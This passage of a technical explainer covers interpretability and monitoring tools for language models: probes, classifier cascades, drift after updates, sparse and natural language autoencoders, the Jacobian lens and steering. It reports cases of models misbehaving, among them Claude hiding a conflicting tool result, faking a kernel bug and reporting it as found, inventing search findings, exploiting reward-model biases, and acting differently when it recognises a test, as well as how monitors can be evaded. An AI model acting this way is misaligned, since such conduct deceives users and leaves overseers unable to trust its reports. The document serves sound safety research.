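A good AUC can therefore be misleading. The best probes by McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUC above 0.91 on conversations from sources they had not trained on. But with the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. In the example above, a probe with those rates would catch 43 faulty requests and flag about 10,000 healthy ones.

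Operators can reduce false alarms with a cascade, in which a slower and more accurate classifier examines only the requests the probe has flagged. Suppose this classifier keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. On average, 85.5 of the 95 true alarms and 10 of the 1,000 false alarms remain, so about 90% of the remaining alarms are correct. The slower classifier examines only about 1,100 requests instead of a million, but the system detects 85.5% of the faults instead of 95%.

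The calculation assumes that the second stage can recognise 99% of the probe's false alarms. If both stages make the same mistakes, for instance because both react to the word "emergency", many more false alarms will remain. The second classifier should therefore use different evidence from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores agreed less closely with those of a separate language model than two language models' scores agreed with each other. They also found that averaging the probe's score with the language model's caught more attacks than either did alone.

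### Cascades at Google and Anthropic

The Gemini cascade lets a request through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the requests in between. Kramár and colleagues report that the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

The error score is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, and lower is better. The window probe scored 2.64% and Flash scored 2.04%. Because of the weighting, these scores are not the share of requests that each classifier got wrong. The margins of error overlap for most of the options, so it isn't certain that the cascade is more accurate than Flash. It is much clearer that the cascade costs less, though not exactly how much less. The paper gives the share of requests sent to Flash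 as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, and either share would normally cost more than one-fiftieth of running Flash on everything.

Anthropic uses a similar design to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), ran separate language models on the input and the output. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points. In the new system by Cunningham and colleagues, a probe reads the activations of all layers while Claude writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores:

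*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier)

A probe that runs during the reply has to score unfinished text, but the training labels describe whole exchanges. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same words. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 for this shared beginning, although nothing in it is harmful yet. The researchers therefore give the most weight in training to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm, so the probe can score the beginning as harmless without much penalty.

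They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token doesn't condemn a whole reply. In service they use a running average instead:

*s*ₜ = α*z*ₜ + (1 − α)*s*ₜ₋₁

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly old scores lose weight in the average. The server only has to store the previous average, which takes almost no memory however long the reply is.

In December 2025, Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A shadow deployment normally scores requests without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage dismissed roughly 99% of what the probe passed on. In a separate test, people hired to break the system made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious gap.

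| Anthropic's system | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Share of live requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier combined with the probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so much of the apparent improvement came before the probe. The probe mainly reduced compute, to an eighth of what the cascade without a probe used. That cascade had a slightly lower refusal rate.

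A refusal rate also doesn't show how many refusals were correct. At 0.05%, the system refuses 500 requests per million. If 100 of those million requests were real attempts to get help with such weapons, at most one refusal in five could be correct.

McKenzie and colleagues instead sent the second stage the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, where the probe was least certain. With several language-model classifiers, this was as accurate as checking every conversation and used a third to a half of the compute. However, their test data was half high-stakes and half low-stakes. In live traffic with few faults, the median request is almost certainly healthy, so an operator would have to select requests from a much higher range of scores.

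### Personal data and invented facts

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, uses probes to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents, so it can remove them before further processing. The interpretability company Goodfire built the probes with Rakuten and published its own figures in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). Goodfire had no access to Rakuten's customer data and trained the probes entirely on synthetic messages in English and Japanese.

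These probes read a second, smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which processes the same message in parallel with the model that answers the customer. This avoids putting hooks on the main server, but the operator has to run an additional model. Because the probes read only the second model, they can classify the text but can't show what went on inside the main one.

Goodfire gave the probe the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of raw activations, and these features worked better when the messages changed from synthetic to real. The probe's F1 score, which combines the share of personal data found with the share of alarms that were right, was 96%. The same Llama model scored 51% when Goodfire asked it to find the data. Language models that did about as well as the probe, such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1, cost 10 to 500 times as much to run.

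A much smaller model that Goodfire trained for this one task did as well as the probes at marking the exact extent of each item, and better when partial matches counted. The comparison therefore supports using probes rather than prompting a language model, but not rather than training an ordinary classifier. Goodfire acknowledges this and argues that a company with many rules to enforce can add more probes to the same model at almost no extra cost.

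Probes for invented facts need more improvement. On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe by Obeso and colleagues had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for the best method based on the model's uncertainty. At a 10% false alarm rate, it caught 65% of the invented items. A stronger version had an AUC of 0.90 and caught 72%.

The stronger version changes the model as well as reading it. It uses LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers, and these alter the activations and therefore the replies. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, a training penalty for changing the output kept the replies close to the original while the AUC remained at 0.89.

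Invented facts can be common, which makes false alarms less of a problem than they are for rare faults. If 20% of the names and dates in an answer are invented, a probe that catches 70% of them with 10% false alarms is right in 64% of its alarms. The remaining false alarms still matter. In one experiment, the system stopped an answer and said it didn't know whenever a token's score passed a threshold. Setting the threshold to meaningfully reduce invented answers also removed about half of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes are not yet reliable enough for production.

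### What happens when the model changes

A probe learns where one version of a model represents a condition. When the developer updates the model, the activations may change while the probe stays the same. The probe may then become less accurate without any error message, a problem called drift.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. The tests covered 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop. After quantisation, which stores the weights or activations with fewer bits, large drops occurred in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases. After further training with LoRA they occurred in 43%, and in 54% when the developer had quantised the model first. Keeping the LoRA matrices separate or merging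 them into the weights made almost no difference, so the drops came from the change in the weights and not from how the server applied it.

The effect also depended on what the probe detected. Probes for personal data had large drops in 57% of cases, compared with only 8% for probes that distinguished unsafe requests from similar but harmless ones. The tests used only two models, so these percentages may not hold for a large commercial model.

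The information usually survives the update. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, most of the lost accuracy returned. An easier repair is to realign the new activations with the old ones, which needs no labels. One way is to run the same prompts through both versions and fit a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, so the old probe works on the result. In a separate test, Duan's realignment repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

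*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes can also keep working after a large change in direction. A probe measures how far an activation lies along **w**. If the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts turns by 45 degrees, the distance between the two groups along the old **w** shrinks to about 71% of its former size, which may still be enough to tell them apart.

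Continued training can do more damage to a probe's accuracy. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model still in training fell almost to chance accuracy within 1,500 more steps. Correcting for rotation alone reversed only about half of the drift. The paper therefore recommends a fixed recalibration procedure for any probe on a model that is still learning.

The threshold needs a separate check because the false-alarm rate can change even when the AUC does not. If an update adds 1 to every raw score, the requests keep their order, so the AUC stays the same, but more of them pass the old threshold. In the example with 100 faults per million requests, raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would reduce the share of alarms that are correct from 8.7% to 4.5%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) scores the same prompts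 before and after an update with the threshold fixed. In one comparison, of the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B, the false-alarm rate changed by no more than a factor of two.

To recalibrate a probe, engineers can keep a set of labelled examples and run it through each new version of the model. If the probe's AUC has fallen, they realign the activations and, if that isn't enough, train a new probe. They then score a fresh sample of ordinary traffic and set the threshold so that only the intended share of healthy requests exceeds it. At a rate of 0.1%, only about ten requests in a sample of 10,000 would exceed the threshold, give or take three by chance. A sample of 100,000 would set the threshold much more precisely, with about 100 requests above it, give or take ten.

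Labelled examples from the live service are especially helpful for training probes. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding just 32 of them to the synthetic data noticeably improved their probes. An operator who has replayed a few dozen confirmed complaints therefore already has useful training data, if privacy rules allow its use.

Missed faults are much harder to count than false alarms. Reviewers can read the flagged requests and see how many are healthy. But in the example, the probe's five missed faults are spread among nearly a million unflagged requests, and a random check of 1,000 of those would find one only about once in 200 attempts. Reviewers have to estimate missed faults from the labelled set instead, which works only for the kinds of fault it contains.

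People can evade monitors, and training a model against its own monitor can make the monitor's readings unreliable. This happened in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) to a probe that was kept fixed during training, when the model's activations shifted across the probe's decision boundary.

### A probe finds only what it was trained to find

A simple probe measures one direction, **w**, in the space of activations. If a different fault changes the activations only at right angles to **w**, the score does not change. More complicated probes can combine several directions, but they are still trained to detect one condition. McKenzie and colleagues warn of blind spots where nobody thought to monitor a relevant concept or collect examples of it.

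Some probes detect faults they weren't trained to find. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on invented names, dates and similar details, and it also detected wrong solutions to mathematics problems, with an AUC of 0.86 on Llama 3.3 70B. It may have learned a more general signal of whether an answer is correct. But the researchers don't expect it to reliably catch a false statement about two real people, because neither name is invented. An operator can't know in advance which other faults a probe will detect.

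OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o without testing specifically for sycophancy. A sycophancy probe might have helped, but someone would first have had to decide to monitor flattery and collect examples of it. A probe for dangerous requests would not have been expected to detect it.

Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the cause. The refund probe may give the same high score whether the model learned the false promise in training or copied it from an outdated note in the harness. The engineer can use the score to choose which sessions to replay, but still has to find out where the promise came from.

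## Finding the cause of a fault nobody anticipated

No probe exists for a fault that nobody expected, so to find its cause, engineers need tools that can describe an activation even when the engineers don't know what to look for. The main ones are sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders. All of them take more work than a probe, so engineers usually apply them to a replayed session, at tokens near the point where the reply went wrong.

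### Features and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks an activation **h** down into parts that are easier to interpret than single neurons:

**h** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₙ**d**ₙ

Here **b** is a constant vector, each **d**ᵢ is a direction from the learned dictionary, and *f*ᵢ is the strength of that feature. The dictionary can hold far more directions than **h** has numbers, but for any one activation nearly all the strengths are zero. In the simplest version, training minimises the error of this approximation plus a penalty for active features:

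‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ Σᵢ |*f*ᵢ|

where **ĥ** is the sum above and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Nobody chooses the features in advance, so the list of active ones can include some that the investigator didn't expect. Because the features have no names, a person or another model has to read the texts in which a feature is strongest and work out what those texts have in common.

The dictionary can also lack the feature that matters. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) examined a version of Claude that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers. For example, it put chocolate into recipes because it had learned that the scoring system favored this. An SAE trained on ordinary text had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the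 biased scoring that explained this habit and dozens of others.

A list of active features shows what the model represented, but not which features affected the reply. An attribution graph estimates this for one particular output. If *z* is the logit of the token the model produced, a simple estimate of feature *i*'s contribution is:

*a*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ × ∂*z*/∂*f*ᵢ

The derivative is the rate at which the logit changes with the feature's strength. For example, if a feature has a strength of 3 and each additional unit would raise the logit by 0.5, its estimated contribution is 1.5. Similar estimates link earlier features to later ones, so an engineer can follow the strongest links back from the wrong word to the prompt. These are only estimates, because a derivative describes the effect of a small change, and removing the feature altogether may have a different effect.

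### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that takes an activation as part of its input and answers a question about that activation, such as "What language is this text in?" To train one, researchers need activations whose content they already know. In one training example, a user asks the assistant for logical paradoxes about quantum mechanics. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer is that it presents such paradoxes.

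Oracles are convenient for following up a suspicion, but the question reveals part of the answer. If an engineer asks whether the model took a user for a Russian speaker, the oracle can produce a plausible yes while making little use of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' test scores by 10% in either direction. When they asked about an answer on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. They had trained their oracles on a single narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

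### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither a question nor labelled activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build it from two modified copies of the model they want to study. The first, the activation verbaliser, receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it in a few short paragraphs. The second, the activation reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If *z* is the description that the verbaliser (AV) writes for **h**, and AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's attempt, the two models learn to minimise the reconstruction loss:

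*L* = average of ‖**h** − AR(*z*)‖²

The average covers activations from a large collection of text. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from whatever the verbaliser currently writes.

This loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English. In some early experiments the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first train both models on a different task. They give Claude Opus 4.5 short pieces of text and ask it to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to this starting point.

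They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − *L* / *L*₀

where *L*₀ is the loss from guessing the average activation every time. If that guess has a loss of 0.5 and the NLA has a loss of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. After the preparatory stage the NLAs scored about 0.3 to 0.4, and after full training they scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstruction is missing the remaining 20% to 40% of the variation. Either the description left something out or the reconstructor failed to use it, and the score doesn't show which. If the fault depends on the missing part, an engineer could read the description carefully and find no mention of the cause. A score of 0.7 also doesn't mean that 70% of the statements in the description are true, because the loss compares vectors and doesn't check statements.

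Each of these NLAs also reads only one layer. On the version of Claude that exploited its scoring system, an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model produced text about biased scoring. Another, trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, often mentioned particular habits but not the idea behind them.

### Why Claude answered English messages in Russian

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered entirely English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. Anthropic investigated this before releasing the model. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the NLA paper, describes one such prompt, in which a distressed user wrote at three in the morning with their mother asleep in the next room and a glass of vodka at hand. Claude replied in Russian.

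When the researchers ran the NLA over the prompt, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating the user as someone whose first language was really Russian, based on very slight cues. The word "vodka" is the obvious explanation, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne".

To check whether this was a general pattern, the researchers took five conversations in which the model had switched to a different language each time, and counted how often the NLA's text named each language. Mentions of the eventual reply's language appeared long before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed close to zero. An NLA that merely tended to mention foreign languages would not have produced this result.

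Because the model persisted in its guess on so little evidence, they suspected that its training data contained faulty pairs of prompts and replies, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for signs of a user's "real" language and answer in it. They searched the training data and found such pairs.

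The NLA gave the researchers only a clue to the faulty data, and they had to think of a training error that would explain it. Their explanation is convincing because it predicted an unusual defect that they then found, although only retraining the model without the faulty pairs would show that those pairs caused the behaviour. OpenAI had no such clue after it rolled back its flattering version of GPT-4o, and could not tell for certain which part of the update had caused the flattery.

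The case also shows why a tool that works without being asked a question is useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question to an oracle would have led them to the same observation.

### Why a tool result of 492 became 491

During the same audit, automated tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising tool outputs. In one test, the user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem using a tool that runs code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user and included an instruction to report results accurately. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned 492.

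The user got the right number because the model's own calculation was correct. If the tool had been right and the model had miscalculated, the same behaviour could have given the user a wrong answer and hidden the evidence that it was wrong.

An engineer reading only the transcript might suspect that the model had misread the tool's output, recalculated the answer afterwards or decided to deceive the user. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had used this stored answer in its reply. References to deception and to an incorrect result appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict at that moment and had not planned to deceive anyone.

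They checked the first part of this account with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model was reading the problem, before the tool returned anything. When the model wrote its answer, its attention drew more strongly on this earlier result than on the tool's 492. The graph, which doesn't depend on generated text, therefore supported the NLA's account of where 491 came from, but it did not settle whether the model intended to deceive.

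Engineers read the NLA's description first because a few paragraphs can quickly suggest a hypothesis. They can then check that hypothesis with an attribution graph, which takes more effort. They can also edit the description, convert the change into a vector and steer the model with it.

### False statements in the descriptions

NLAs regularly invent details. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, one description of a short poem about a rabbit quotes "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that is not in the prompt.

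Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts to find out which of its statements deserve more trust. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split the NLA's descriptions into separate claims and compared each one with the text. General themes were right more often than names, quotations and other details. For example, the NLA correctly identified the subject of a passage about Korean historical records but also named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Most of the false claims were still related to the text.

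The researchers also compared the description of the last token with those of the tokens just before it, and found that claims that recurred were more likely to be true. However, repeated claims are not independent evidence, because the same verbaliser wrote them all from similar activations and may have repeated a mistake.

They also tried using the reconstructor to check the claims in a description. Deleting a true claim generally harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too irregular to judge single claims reliably. More training didn't help much either, since the share of false claims stayed roughly constant while the reconstruction improved.

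All these tests concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. A diagnosis depends on claims about the model's internal state, such as that it represented the user as a Russian speaker, and a transcript cannot confirm those directly. The error rates for these claims may be higher or lower. An engineer should therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens, discard descriptions of events that are not in the log, and test whatever remains by another method.

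### What it costs to run

An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation it reads. An average ShareGPT exchange has 760 tokens, so describing all of them would take about 380,000 tokens, nearly 700 times as many as the original reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Engineers therefore can't use NLAs to monitor live traffic continuously, and must choose which parts of a long session to read.

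Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. An operator may not have to repeat this after every update, since the researchers saw NLAs transfer well between versions of the same model, though they did not study this carefully. They have released their code and several trained NLAs for open models.

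To reduce the number of descriptions needed, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, averaged the activations of neighbouring tokens and described the average. With windows of 64 tokens, a transcript of 10,000 tokens needs 157 descriptions instead of 10,000. How well this works depends on how widely the relevant information is spread. In one test, a model had made up a result after a tool failed, and its activations showed signs of this throughout the made-up passage. Averaging made the NLA more likely to mention the fabrication, until the window became longer than the passage. In another test, a model was keeping a secret word, and signs of the word appeared mainly at the start of its reply. Averaging made the word harder to find. An engineer who doesn't yet know the fault can't know which case applies, so it is worth trying more than one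 window size.

### Can a good reconstruction come from a false description?

Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training rewards a sentence for containing enough information to identify an activation, even if the sentence is wrong about what the activation does. When the NLA named the wrong Korean chronicle, for example, the name still indicated that the passage was about Korean history, which may have been enough for the reconstructor.

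Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one published NLA, using its reconstructor as the judge. Descriptions of the right activation beat descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then changed one claim in each description so that it contradicted the conversation. The original beat the altered version only 60.2% of the time. With just 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this is compatible with guessing, which would give 50%. The result fits the finding by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that the reconstructor is a poor judge of single claims.

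An engineer who has the conversation can catch such errors without the reconstructor. Denamganaï acknowledges that the test covers only this easiest kind of claim, not claims about the model's own processing. In the same experiment, an unrelated model reworded the descriptions without changing their meaning, and the reconstruction was almost as accurate, so the two halves of the NLA were probably not using a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached the same conclusion by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French.

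Another objection is that the descriptions may sound like an inner monologue because Opus 4.5 wrote that way. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* points out that the verbaliser learned to write from Opus 4.5's guesses at what a model might be thinking, and that the training penalty then keeps its text close to those guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the guesses introduce unknown biases. They tried to limit these by using mainly ordinary text instead of conversations with an assistant, but did not examine the effect closely.

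The verbaliser could also draw conclusions that the original model never drew, because it is itself a complete language model. An SAE has much less capacity to do this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features generally supported the NLA's claims, but the claims were often more specific than the features, which makes the agreement hard to measure.

Work by Bazzani and Mossing, who also helped develop the original NLAs, comes closest to answering these criticisms. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better from NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text itself. The verbaliser receives only the activation, so the descriptions must have contained real information about the text that the model could not readily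 state when asked.

They also reduced the number of false claims by having a language model reward true statements about the text and penalise false ones during the last 50 rounds of training. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, although the NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different remedy, which is to reconstruct the source text from the activation and then have a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction. An engineer can inspect the reconstruction before trusting the answer.

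Other results by Bazzani and Mossing support the critics. Longer training kept improving the reconstruction, but the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about how the model solved mathematics problems. All these tests used Qwen3-8B, which is much smaller than the models that companies audit.

In a test especially relevant to diagnosis, they gave the model a multiple-choice question with a misleading hint. When it answered wrongly, they used the NLA's text to judge whether the hint was responsible. After the first 100 rounds of training, neither more training nor any of their changes to the method improved these judgements. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, an engineer who wants to know whether a hint caused an error should remove the hint and run the model again.

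### Reading the words a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method that produces single words instead of paragraphs. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the residual stream would alter the final layer's vectors, at the same token and at later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

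*J* = average of ∂**h**(final layer, token *t*′) / ∂**h**(this layer, token *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

To read an activation **h**, they multiply it by *J* and convert the result into scores for all the words in the vocabulary, using the same final step as the model itself:

scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J***h**))

Here *W* is the model's own matrix for computing logits, and norm is a rescaling. The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model output, now or later, across many contexts, though many of them never appear in the reply.

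Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. As the model wrote the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Seeing these intermediate steps could help an engineer find where a silent calculation went wrong.

The lens also showed assessments that the models had not put in writing. In the audit of Opus 4.6, the model had to find a bug in an operating-system kernel, failed, and decided to insert a fake one and report it as a discovery. The word "panic" appeared when it changed its plan, and "fake" appeared as it wrote that it would "add" something, before its text hinted at deception. In another case, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results, ignored them and reported invented findings. While it was reading the results, the top words included "fake" and "injection", which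 suggests that it had recognised an attempt to manipulate it through the search tool. Judging by the reply alone, it would have seemed that the model had failed to read the results.

Once engineers have calculated *J*, each lens reading takes two matrix multiplications and a rescaling, whereas an NLA generates 500 tokens of text. They can therefore scan every token and layer of a session with the lens and use the NLA only where something odd appears. *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model.

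The researchers call the set of these representations a "global workspace", after a theory in neuroscience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that people are unaware of most of what their brains do, such as adjusting posture, but can describe a small part of it and use it in deliberate reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar division in Claude. When they suppressed the workspace, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

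The workspace is a small part of the activations. When the researchers split the vector for a concept into the part inside the workspace and the rest, the part inside typically accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance. They told the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and swapped the vector for its choice with the vector for another item. Swapping only the workspace part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the other 93% or so did this in only 5%. An NLA description that explains 70% of the variance could therefore still miss the small part that determines what the model reports.

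A model may have information even when the lens doesn't show the word for it. When the model had to continue a passage set in the past, it used the right tense, but "past" appeared among the top words only when the researchers asked when the events took place. Routine processing can therefore affect a reply without entering the workspace, and it may cause some faults. The basic lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to write. Its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers it shows little more than the next word.

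The lens results also cast some doubt on part of the 492 diagnosis. Gurnee and colleagues describe a very similar case from the same audit, in which the model silently replaced a tool's wrong value with the correct one. The lens showed the word "hiding" before the tool returned its result and "secret" immediately afterwards. The researchers attribute "hiding" to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private, and "secret" could have the same origin. Still, ideas of concealment were active before the model wrote its answer, and the NLA's descriptions had not shown this.

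### When the model recognises a test

Engineers and auditors often study a model by putting it in invented situations. A model may behave differently if it recognises these as tests, and it doesn't always write down that it has. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, but the NLA's text described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

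To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and ran the NLA on them. Another model classified whether each description referred to a test, and one positive classification was enough to count the whole transcript. Two of the researchers checked 186 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 97% of them.

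The measured rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and the model never mentioned a test in its replies on seven of those ten. Anthropic's summary gives the rates for two of the tests and for real conversations, and the paper gives the rate for Claude Code.

| Transcripts | Share in which the NLA indicated awareness of a test |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
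| Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Real claude.ai conversations, from users who allowed training on them | Under 1% |

Both of the flagged Claude Code sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA had picked up their subject. Such errors add up because the method flags a transcript if even one of 50 tokens is positive. If the NLA and the judge wrongly flagged one token in a thousand, they would flag almost 5% of ordinary transcripts. The method can also miss real cases. On the blackmail test, it found awareness less often than the model openly stated it, probably because the NLA read only 50 tokens from a reply of several thousand, and the statement was a small part of that reply. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to the statement did not mention a test.

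Nobody can directly observe whether the model "believes" it is in a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. The measured rate rose when they steered the model towards representing a test and fell when they steered it away. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers recommend using the measure only for comparisons, since a rate of 20% does not mean that the model considers a test 20% likely.

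Engineers trying to reproduce a fault may rebuild the session with invented customer data or simulated tools and let the model write a new reply. If the model detects the imitation, it may behave better than it did with the customer, and the fault may not appear. Replaying the recorded tokens avoids this risk because the copy only processes them and writes nothing new.

Gurnee and colleagues measured how much this can matter in a version of the blackmail test. In 71% of runs, Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of the 180 runs. They then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", from its activations. After that, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still behaved well in the other 167, so recognising the test was only one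 reason for its good behaviour. But an engineer who had seen only the first 180 runs would have concluded that the fault did not exist.

Before trusting a rebuilt session, engineers can therefore measure awareness in both it and the original recording, using the same NLA, judge and number of tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this kind of comparison on evaluations, not on rebuilt customer sessions, where simulated tool results could reveal the imitation as easily as the prompt could. The measure is also noisy, so a single pair of sessions would provide little evidence. If the rate of awareness is clearly higher over many rebuilt sessions than in the recordings, the engineers should make the imitation more realistic before they conclude that the fault has gone.

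## Testing a diagnosis by changing the state

An NLA description or a probe score can show what a model represented when it made a mistake, but not whether the mistake depended on that representation. Suppose engineers are studying the shop's chatbot that falsely promises refunds, and they find a direction in its activations that is strong whenever it does so. The direction may cause the promises, or it may only reflect that a customer is asking for money back, in which case the model would make the same promises without it. The direction and the promises would occur together either way, so readings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Engineers can test this by removing the direction and changing nothing else. The promises should become rarer if the direction causes them and continue as before if it doesn't.

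### Four ways to change an activation

To find a direction for a behaviour, engineers usually compare examples that show it with examples that don't. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, starts from the average difference between the activations for *N* matched pairs of answers:

(1/*N*) Σᵢ (**h**ᵢ⁺ − **h**ᵢ⁻)

The plus sign marks answers with the behaviour and the minus sign marks answers without it. Let **v** be this vector scaled to length 1. The component of an activation **h** along **v** is then **h** · **v**, and engineers can change it in several ways:

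Steering: **h**′ = **h** + *a***v**

Ablation: **h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **v**)**v**

Patching: **h**′ = **h** from another run

Capping: **h**′ = **h** − max(**h** · **v** − *c*, 0)**v**

Steering adds a fixed amount *a* of the direction to the activation, where *a* can be negative. Ablation removes the component. Patching replaces the activation with one that the model computed at the same place in another run, such as one in which it answered correctly. Capping reduces the component to a ceiling *c* if it is above *c*.

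Suppose **h** has length 100 and a component of 8 along **v**. By Pythagoras, the rest of the vector has a squared length of 100² − 8² = 9,936. Capping the component at 5 changes the length of **h** to √(9,936 + 5²), or 99.8. Adding 50 to the original component instead raises it to 58 and the length to √(9,936 + 58²), or 115.3.

| Intervention | New component along **v** | Distance moved | New length |
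|---|---|---|---|
| Capping at 5 | 5 | 3 | 99.8 |
| Ablation | 0 | 8 | 99.7 |
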